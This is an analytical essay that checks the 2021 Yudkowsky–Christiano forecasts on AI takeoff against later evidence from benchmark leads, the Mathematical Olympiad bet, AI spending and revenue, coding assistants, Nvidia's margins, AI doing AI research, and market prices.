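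A method this simple could probably have worked earlier. Researchers at Stanford and Google had trained a model on its own successful reasoning in March 2022, and OpenAI finished training GPT-4 that summer. But DeepSeek found that reinforcement learning worked less well on a smaller model, so the method needed a capable enough starting model. OpenAI had also been working on related methods, and published research on rewarding individual reasoning steps in May 2023. The delay after GPT-4 was therefore perhaps a year or two, and some of that time went to ordinary research.

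Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that reasoning improved models about as much as a tenfold increase in training compute would, though it makes them more expensive to use. At the yearly tripling assumed earlier, that is 2.1 years of progress. The gain is smaller on the Epoch Capabilities Index, where o1 scored 142.7 in December 2024 and the best model without reasoning scored 135.2. Models without reasoning had been improving by about 6 points a year, so o1 was about 15 months ahead of their trend. By either measure, reasoning was a large gain, but smaller than those of AlexNet and AlphaGo Zero.

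Secrecy didn't protect OpenAI's lead for long. DeepSeek previewed its reasoning model ten weeks after OpenAI previewed o1. R1 scored 139.7 on the index, ahead of the o1 preview from four months earlier and 3 points behind the full o1 from the previous month. To explain why this happens, Branwen's essay quotes the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who thought the only secret of the atomic bomb worth keeping was that it could be built, because scientists who know a problem has an answer are already halfway to solving it. By announcing o1, OpenAI let everyone know that such a model could be built.

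### How long a lead lasts

GPT-4 led the index for about a year after its release in March 2023, and Epoch AI found that no later model had led for as long. The second-longest lead, o1's, lasted a little over three months. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year while today's top models barely survive seven weeks*, the lead changed 17 times from February 2024, and the median lead lasted about seven weeks.

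This makes the companies' positions look less stable than they were. In eight of the 17 changes in Epoch AI's table, one OpenAI model replaced another. From September 12, 2024, when the first reasoning models appeared, until Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 took the lead on June 9, 2026, OpenAI held first place on all but 39 of 635 days, and Google held it on the rest.

OpenAI's lead was often small, though. At the end of May 2026, its best model scored 161.7, and the best competing model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, scored 157.7. The uncertainty ranges overlapped, and even if the difference was real, it equaled only about three and a half months of progress at the recent rate. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra has since scored 167, according to Epoch AI's September 2026 figures.

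That rate is itself faster than it used to be. Epoch AI estimated that the best score rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterwards, though the earliest scores are very uncertain. Its later figure is 14 points a year since September 2024. The acceleration roughly coincides with the arrival of reasoning models, which suggests that a new method can matter a great deal without causing a sudden jump. An increase from 6 to 14 points a year looks small at first, but after two years it adds up to 16 points, or nearly three years of progress at the slower rate. (This probably overstates the effect of reasoning, because companies put less effort into other models once it had proved itself.)

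Competitors aren't far behind the best model. Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, or 8 points. At 14 points a year, 8 points would be closer to seven months, so the lag depends on how one measures it. Epoch AI also found that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. It estimated that even open models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card were only about a year behind the best systems in 2025.

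All these figures compare publicly known models, so they would leave out a much better model that a company kept to itself, as DeepMind did with Gopher for a year. They also come from a period when people still did most AI research, so they don't settle how much a short lead would be worth if AI could rapidly improve itself.

### A benchmark that leapt

One test has shown much faster progress than the index. ARC-AGI-3, from the nonprofit ARC Prize, puts an AI system in simple games without telling it the rules or the goal. Humans can solve all of them. The best model at the test's launch in March 2026 scored 0.5 percent, according to ARC Prize's paper on the test. By July the best score was 30 percent, and in September GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7 percent on ARC Prize's standard harness, the software that connects a model to the games.

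Over the same six months, the best score on the Epoch index rose from 158.6 to 167. That is about 17 points a year, only a little above the recent trend. The score on a single test can jump while general ability rises steadily, because test scores usually follow an S-shaped curve. They stay near zero while the problems are too hard, climb quickly as models become able to solve them, and level off near 100 percent.

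Suppose each extra point on the index multiplies the odds of success on ARC-AGI-3 (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) by 1.65. The best model at the March launch, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 155 on the index, 12 points below Astra. A 12-point gain would raise the odds about 400-fold, which turns a 0.5 percent success rate into 67 percent. None of those 12 points has to represent an unusual advance.

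The curve is only part of the explanation. Claude Opus 5 scored 161.6 on the index in July. By the same calculation, it should have scored about 12 percent on ARC-AGI-3, but it scored 30 percent. Companies may have started working on this kind of game once the test appeared, since they had little reason to before. The surrounding software also matters. On the day Astra scored 62.7 percent, it scored 99.9 percent with another harness that used OpenAI's own tools for managing the model's memory.

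Neither result is good evidence of a jump in general ability. ARC-AGI-3 had no earlier trend for comparison, and a score that starts near zero can rise a hundredfold with little practical effect. However, because the index averages dozens of tests, it would show only a small change if a new ability emerged that mattered much more than the others.

### Slow to start, quick to copy

In each of the four cases, developers took longer to use a method than their rivals took to follow. The dates at which each method became available are rough:

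| Advance | When it became possible | When a developer did it | Close follower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scaling up to GPT-3 | About 2018 | May 2020 | Gopher, 7 months later |
| More data for each parameter | January 2020 | March 2022 | LLaMA, 11 months later |
| A popular chatbot | About 2021 | November 2022 | Bard, 4 months later |
| Trained reasoning | About 2023 | September 2024 | DeepSeek-R1, 4 months later |

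Someone who shares Yudkowsky's view can point to the delays. Rich companies with excellent researchers took a year or two to use methods that were public and often cheap, and with GPT-3 a smaller organization with unusual beliefs had to go first. If they could overlook opportunities that OpenAI had practically advertised, they could easily overlook one that nobody had written about. GPT-3 also shows how a delay can allow a sudden increase in scale, because OpenAI could make a model 117 times as large as GPT-2 for only a few million dollars.

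Someone who shares Christiano's view can point out that each advance produced something useful before anything overwhelming, so others could see it and copy it. OpenAI gained a valuable business from going first with chatbots and reasoning models, but rivals were usually only months behind. A hundredfold increase in scale is also much harder now that the largest training runs cost hundreds of millions of dollars. GPT-3 is therefore a poor guide to what would happen if companies were slow to use some other method today, unless that method could be tried at full strength without an enormous training run.

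## What each side predicted in 2021 and what happened

Yudkowsky and Christiano can each explain most of the record after the fact, so what they wrote beforehand is better evidence. In the comments on their September 2021 conversation, Christiano offered to bet on any question about AI, science or technology that Yudkowsky chose. He thought people shouldn't claim that events had proved them right unless they could say in advance what they expected. The two made one real bet and a number of looser statements, most of them Christiano's.

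### Why bets were hard to agree

Yudkowsky described his own story as business as usual until the world suddenly starts to end, and Christiano's as smooth growth that ends the world smoothly. Both stories begin with some ordinary years. Both men knew that good forecasters mostly extend existing trends, and each thought his own view was the normal one.

A week later, in the discussion among Christiano and colleagues, Yudkowsky imagined how negotiating a bet would go. He would point out that AI systems were taking less and less time to get from human level to far above it. Christiano would say this was a fine trend and he expected it to continue. Yudkowsky would protest that it was his trend, and they would fail to agree on a bet.

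Cotra suggested betting on how many of a basket of performance measures would rise above their trends within two or three years. Yudkowsky agreed that a basket would show the disagreement better, but he doubted they could agree on what counted as a break. He also expected any trend measured by a benchmark to hold at least once more, partly because developers work to raise the score. People's impressions of a system's intelligence would be harder to game, but also harder to bet on.

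Even good questions would have done little to settle the disagreement. Christiano imagined events that he thought were 5 percent likely and Yudkowsky thought were 20 percent likely. Suppose they had found five such events, all independent. If none happened, the odds would shift toward Christiano's view by a factor of (0.95/0.80)⁵, or about 2.4. If exactly one happened, the odds would shift toward Yudkowsky's view by a factor of 4 × (0.80/0.95)⁴, or about 2.

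Betting was also awkward. Christiano offered to bet that world output would grow 10 percent in some year before AI ended the world, then noticed that Yudkowsky couldn't win until the world had ended.

### The Mathematical Olympiad

In November 2021 Yudkowsky and Christiano discussed when an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly contest for school students. Christiano thought this was significantly more than five years away. His median guess, made with little thought, was that in five years programs would solve 10 percent of the problems shortlisted for the contest, not counting geometry and one type of inequality.

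Yudkowsky said he wouldn't be surprised by some shocking headlines in 2023 and an AI winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2024. Christiano gave that about a 1 percent chance, and gold by the end of 2025 less than 4 percent. When a commenter pointed out that the forecast on Metaculus, a forecasting site, was about 8 percent, Yudkowsky said his own was at least 16. Christiano then looked through recent contests, found that solving four problems was sometimes enough for gold, and raised his estimate for gold to 8 percent. He kept 4 percent for an AI solving the hardest problem in any contest from 2022 to 2025.

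Christiano and Yudkowsky bet reputation rather than money, and they ignored the original challenge's rule that the program had to be open-source. In a post the following February, Christiano wrote that a gold medal would earn Yudkowsky one bit of credit, meaning it would double the odds in his favor, because Yudkowsky's 16 percent was twice Christiano's 8 percent. He also said a gold medal might raise his own probability of a sudden takeoff from 30 to 50 percent.

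In July 2024, two Google DeepMind programs solved four problems and finished one point short of gold, though they took up to three days on some of them. A year later, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced a language model that had solved five problems within the contest's time limits. Both scored 35 points out of 42, the minimum for gold. The contest's graders marked DeepMind's answers, and three former medalists marked OpenAI's. Both models wrote their proofs in English, although the original challenge had asked for proofs that a computer could check. A week later, the AI company Harmonic reported a gold-level result with computer-checkable proofs.

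Yudkowsky therefore won. Others had also expected more progress than Christiano did, but many specialists had expected less. Alexander Wei, who announced OpenAI's result, recalled that his doctoral adviser had asked him in 2021 to forecast AI's progress in mathematics by July 2025. Wei had predicted a score of 30 percent on a much easier set of problems and had thought everyone else was too optimistic.

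Christiano's forecast about the hardest problem held, but only on a technicality. He normally counted problem 6 as the hardest, but used problem 3 instead if it was about combinatorics and problem 6 was about algebra. That exception applied in 2024, when DeepMind solved problem 6, which only five human contestants had solved, but not problem 3. In 2025 neither company's model solved problem 6.

The result is better evidence about how fast AI progressed than about whether it progressed in jumps. Programs had solved four problems the year before, enough for a silver medal, so people had a year's notice before programs solved five. Christiano had also said that if an AI did win gold, it had only a 20 percent chance of solving all six, and he suspected that Yudkowsky would say 50 percent. Yudkowsky never gave a figure, but if Christiano guessed correctly, the unsolved problem would shift the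 odds back toward Christiano by a factor of 0.8/0.5, or 1.6, which nearly cancels the factor of two.

Yudkowsky proposed treating early AI success at the International Mathematical Olympiad as a sign that his view was right, and huge increases in economic output as a sign that Christiano's was. He called this "a pretty bare portfolio". AI has since won gold, and world output is still growing at about 3 percent a year.

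### Spending on AI

In the same conversation, Christiano estimated that the world was spending around $10 billion a year on AI research and development, and around $100 billion on computer hardware research. He expected spending to reach something like trillions before takeoff, mostly in the hope of future profit, with revenues probably in the trillions too. Yudkowsky said this sounded "pretty darn prohibited" on his model. He thought investment would grow that fast only if someone found a way to make huge profits from AI that regulators couldn't effectively block, as had happened with Bitcoin.

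Capital spending by Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta was about $130 billion in 2021. Tom's Hardware reported in 2026 that it had reached $410 billion in 2025, and that the four companies planned to spend about $725 billion in 2026. That would bring their total for the two years to more than $1.1 trillion, though not all of this is for AI, and data centers aren't the same as research.

Revenue is much smaller. Reuters reported that Anthropic's annualized revenue had passed $65 billion by the end of July 2026, and The Business Times put OpenAI's above $40 billion in August. Annualized revenue is roughly a recent month's revenue multiplied by twelve. Together the two companies' figures come to a little over $100 billion, before costs.

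Christiano was clearly right about the direction of spending, and he made his prediction when most people would have found $725 billion a year absurd. He also said he would move toward Yudkowsky's view if the world went from having spent $100 billion on AI research in total to spending $1 trillion in a single year. Spending has not jumped that abruptly, since the four companies' capital spending grew by an average of about 41 percent a year from 2021 to 2026.

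It is harder to say how much this counts against Yudkowsky. The trillions a year that he thought his model ruled out haven't arrived, although another year of growth like the last would take the four companies' spending to about $1.3 trillion. He had also made an exception for products that escape heavy regulation, which include the ones that have made the most money so far.

### Coding assistants

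Christiano's most precise forecast was that revenue from OpenAI's Codex would start below $10 million a year and then double every year. Yudkowsky said he would have no right to be surprised if the technology stagnated for five years, or if it took a massive leap in two and programmers everywhere adopted it. He half-offered to bet against Christiano's steady doubling, on "literally anything else but that". Christiano wanted to bet on whether revenue would be above or below a set figure, but they never agreed on a bet.

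Codex first reached customers through GitHub Copilot, which went on general sale in June 2022 at $10 a month. Microsoft said 400,000 people subscribed in the first month. If all of them had paid for a year, revenue would have been $48 million, but many were on a free trial.

Revenue that doubled yearly from $10 million in June 2022 would have reached about $130 million by February 2026. The annualized revenue of Anthropic's Claude Code alone was over $2.5 billion by then, about 20 times as much. Cursor, a coding product from another company, had passed $1 billion in November 2025. Growing from $10 million to $2.5 billion in that time requires revenue to increase about 4.5-fold a year.

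Yudkowsky would therefore have won the bet he tentatively offered, though betting on "anything else" against a precise forecast usually wins. Christiano's broader claim, that the tools would start out poor and improve in many small steps, describes what happened fairly well. Early Copilot mostly completed the line a programmer was typing, later tools answered questions about whole files, and by 2025 they could carry out tasks by themselves. Claude Code reached $1 billion six months after its general release. That looks like a jump for Anthropic alone, but customers were already paying for several similar products.

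Revenue is also an imperfect measure of how useful the technology is. Yudkowsky pointed out that competition could keep a company's income far below the value of its product to customers. Christiano's forecast may be even further off if we measure usefulness instead of revenue.

### Nvidia's markup

Christiano said that Nvidia's lead over competitors let it sell its graphics processors for about ten times what they cost to make. He guessed that the lead wouldn't last, since Google had caught up quickly with its own AI chips. He predicted that customers would eventually move away from graphics processors and that Nvidia couldn't maintain its markup. He also expected Nvidia's shares to do worse than those of other companies exposed to AI, and was willing to use the chipmaker TSMC for the comparison.

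Nvidia's gross margin, the share of revenue left after the cost of making its products, rose from about 65 percent in the fiscal year that ended in January 2022 to 75 percent three years later. This means its average price went from about 2.9 times cost to 4 times cost. These averages cover everything Nvidia sells, so they are lower than Christiano's figure for its AI chips. According to Fortune, Nvidia took in $96.2 billion in the quarter that ended in July 2026, more than three times its revenue in the entire fiscal year that ended in January 2022.

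The comparison of share prices also went badly for Christiano. At the end of 2022, TSMC's and Nvidia's shares were both down by a little over a third from the time of the September 2021 conversation. By the end of 2025, TSMC's had risen to about 2.5 times their price at the time of the conversation, and Nvidia's to more than eight times.

He may still be right about the eventual move. Google trains its Gemini models on its own chips, and in October 2025 Anthropic agreed to use up to a million of them. But five years is a long time to keep such a margin when every large technology company can see it and wants a share.

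Yudkowsky can't claim this outcome as a success, because he didn't predict it. Christiano invited him to predict the opposite, and told him that if he declined, he shouldn't say afterwards that reality had proved him right. Yudkowsky replied that he didn't feel he had a counter-prediction, though he asked how Nvidia kept such a lead and said it sounded like "a pretty un-Paul-ish state of affairs". The outcome is evidence that Christiano overestimates how quickly competition wears down a lead in a very profitable business, but not that anyone overlooked the business.

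### AI in AI research

Christiano expected AI to automate AI research gradually, before anything decisive happened. At some point people and AI together would make progress twice as fast as people alone. The speed might double again after six more months, and again three months after that. He was measuring speed by the whole field's output, including the delays that AI can't remove. Yudkowsky thought AI doing all the research sounded like something that would come after the end of the world, but he didn't want to commit to that before he understood what Christiano meant.

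Anthropic has published the most detailed figures. It says Claude wrote over 80 percent of the code the company adopted in May 2026, up from a few percent before February 2025. It says Claude led 26 percent of its AI research and development in August 2026, under human supervision, compared with less than 1 percent in February. OpenAI said in September 2026 that it had built an automated research intern that could do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. According to Help Net Security, people still had to step in on more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed successfully.

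Both companies are describing their own products, and Anthropic used its own models to rate how much of the work Claude was leading. If the figures are roughly right, AI is taking over research in stages that people can observe, as Christiano said it would. But the stages are passing quickly. Going from 1 percent to 26 percent takes 4.7 doublings, or about one every five or six weeks.

Even if AI did its 26 percent of the work instantly and everything else took as long as before, research would go only 1/(1 − 0.26), or about 1.35, times as fast. To double the speed this way, AI would have to do half the work instantly. The figures therefore don't show that the field has reached the point at which Christiano expected the doublings to begin, and the later part of his forecast remains untested.

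### What Yudkowsky said

Yudkowsky made fewer forecasts, mostly about what kinds of things would happen. Because of his view of regulation, he thought income was most likely to rise suddenly in coding assistants or romantic chatbots. He could imagine that in ten years there would be a much better Codex, self-driving cars in many countries, and a $100 billion chatbot companion industry.

He chose well with coding. Chatbot companions have earned little by comparison. The market researcher Appfigures expected companion apps to take in about $120 million in 2025. Self-driving cars have spread slowly, and Waymo, the largest American service, gave about 15 million rides that year. That fits his view of regulation, but the technology was also hard to perfect. Governments have mostly let companies build data centers, as Christiano expected.

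Yudkowsky also doubted that making language models larger would keep improving them. In the discussion among Christiano and colleagues, Cotra understood him to be saying that people wouldn't find GPT-4 more coherent than GPT-3, and she suggested a bet on it. Yudkowsky appears to have gone further in a comment on the published transcript, after reports that OpenAI didn't plan to make GPT-4 much bigger. He guessed that adding layers had basically stopped improving the real quality of the output at GPT-3's level.

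This was wrong. By outside estimates, GPT-4 took about 60 times as much computing power as GPT-3. In OpenAI's own tests, people preferred its answers to those of GPT-3.5, an improved version of GPT-3, on 70 percent of prompts. Christiano had been ready to trust the trends relating model size to performance. Of the bets they discussed but didn't make, he would most clearly have won this one.

Yudkowsky's main claim was that the path to general AI need not lie where investment is heaviest. In November 2021, while discussing the game-playing program EfficientZero with Christiano, he asked whether Christiano's view depended on denying this. Christiano agreed that it depended on something like that.

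He also said that a big AI application that came from a clever insight in an uncrowded field would seriously challenge his view. For instance, he would be truly surprised if the EfficientZero paper turned out to be crucial to making robots work. He didn't want to rule out small surprises, and thought it quite plausible that ten competent people could do significantly better than Google Translate.

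No clear example of the kind Yudkowsky described has appeared since 2021. Chatbots, coding agents and reasoning models all grew out of language models, which attracted more money every year. This is only mild evidence for Christiano, because Yudkowsky never ruled out that well-funded approaches would produce the advances leading up to the decisive system. He expects the decisive system itself to be the exception, and it doesn't exist yet.

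### Whether investors priced AI late

If investors were slow to see AI coming, people who saw it earlier should have been able to get rich, and apparently they could have. Nvidia's shares rose about 600-fold between the end of 2012, the year of AlexNet, and the end of 2025, while the S&P 500 rose about 4.8-fold. Even someone who bought Nvidia on the day ChatGPT came out would have had 11 times their money by the end of 2025. If the shares were mispriced, anyone with a brokerage account could have exploited the error by buying them.

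But a large gain doesn't prove the original price was wrong. Suppose an investor in 2012 thought there was a 0.8 percent chance of a 600-fold rise and that otherwise the shares would become worthless. The average result would have been 0.008 × 600, or 4.8 times the investment, which is what the index returned. Investors would have been wrong to neglect Nvidia only if the evidence in 2012 justified a higher chance, or if they undervalued its video game chip business. We also think of Nvidia because it won, but people who expected a boom in AI could just as reasonably have bought Intel.

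Christiano's own investments show the difficulty. He worked in AI, expected enormous growth and had made what he called a large AI bet, but he had moved most of his Nvidia money into other semiconductor companies. He told Yudkowsky that those shares had risen 50 percent over the previous year while Nvidia had risen 70 percent, and that he liked the bet even more for the next year. Yudkowsky later talked of investing his $6,000 retirement account in Christiano's and Shulman's picks to test their way of thinking. By the end of 2025, $6,000 in TSMC would have become about $15,000, compared with about $9,000 in the S&P 500 and $50,000 in Nvidia. Christiano's foresight about AI had some value, but he misjudged which company would keep the profits.

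The best-known fund built on such foresight is Situational Awareness, which the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner started in 2024. The Wall Street Journal reported that it returned 47 percent after fees in the first half of 2025, when the S&P 500 returned about 6 percent. That is impressive, but six months is a short record. If a fund like this typically varies by 40 percent a year, it varies by about 28 percent in half a year, and beating the index by 41 points is then about 1.5 times the typical variation. A fund with no skill would do that well about 7 percent of the time. Among 20 such funds, there is a chance of nearly 80 percent that at least one would, and newspapers would write about that one. (The 40 percent and the 20 funds are assumptions.)

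Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish (2023), in *AGI and the EMH*, looked at interest rates instead of shares. ("EMH" is the efficient market hypothesis.) People who expect to be much richer soon have less reason to save, and so do people who expect to die soon. Borrowers then have to offer more interest. In a simple version of the argument, the interest rate after inflation is

r = ρ + γg + δ,

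where ρ is people's impatience, g is the expected growth in their spending, γ measures how quickly extra money loses its value to them as they get richer, and δ is the yearly chance of extinction. With ρ at 1 percent, γ at 1 and growth at 2 percent, the rate is 3 percent. It rises to 11 percent if people expect 10 percent growth, or to 8 percent if they expect ordinary growth and a 5 percent chance of extinction every year.

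In January 2023, 30-year American government bonds paid about 1.5 percent after inflation. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish concluded from this low rate that investors weren't expecting transformative AI, whether safe or deadly, within about 30 years. They argued that people who did expect it were either wrong or could make money by betting on higher rates.

By late 2025 the rate was about 2.5 percent, so that bet had probably made money, but government borrowing and central bank policy could easily account for one percentage point. Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi found in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025) that long-term rates typically fell in the weeks after major AI models came out in 2023 and 2024, the opposite of what the simple argument predicts. Some investors may have saved more because they felt less certain about the future. The interest rate may also be slow to reflect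 what a few people believe, because they would need an enormous amount of money to move it.

Together, the prices suggest that investors underrated AI for much of the decade before ChatGPT, though hindsight makes the error look larger than it was. This supports Yudkowsky's opinion of markets more than his forecast. Someone with a hidden method needs investors to keep overlooking it until it is decisive, but after ChatGPT, investors took a year or two to start spending enormous sums on AI.

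### What neither view forbids

Most of the evidence cited in this dispute fits both views. Neither man would have been surprised if coding assistants had stagnated for five years. Both views are also consistent with steadily rising benchmark scores, sudden progress by small teams on neglected games, and 3 percent growth in world output in 2026. Christiano expects a four-year doubling of output shortly before takeoff, but he gave no date for it.

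AI revenue is a harder case, because Yudkowsky's view sets no definite limit on it. Suppose someone who expected a sudden takeoff had predicted that AI's yearly revenue would level off somewhere between $10 million and $10 trillion until the decisive system arrived, and had considered each of the six tenfold ranges equally likely. Revenue of $100 billion has already passed four of those ranges, which this person would have given a one-in-three chance. Someone who thought revenue was bound to get this far would have given it nearly 100 percent. The odds should therefore have shifted threefold toward gradual progress.

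Someone like Byrnes, who thinks the decisive method has little to do with language models, can answer that he never held such a belief. He would estimate chatbot revenue from the market for chatbots. This answer is fair as long as language models remain just a large industry. If they transformed the economy before his method arrived, a gradual takeoff would have happened without it.
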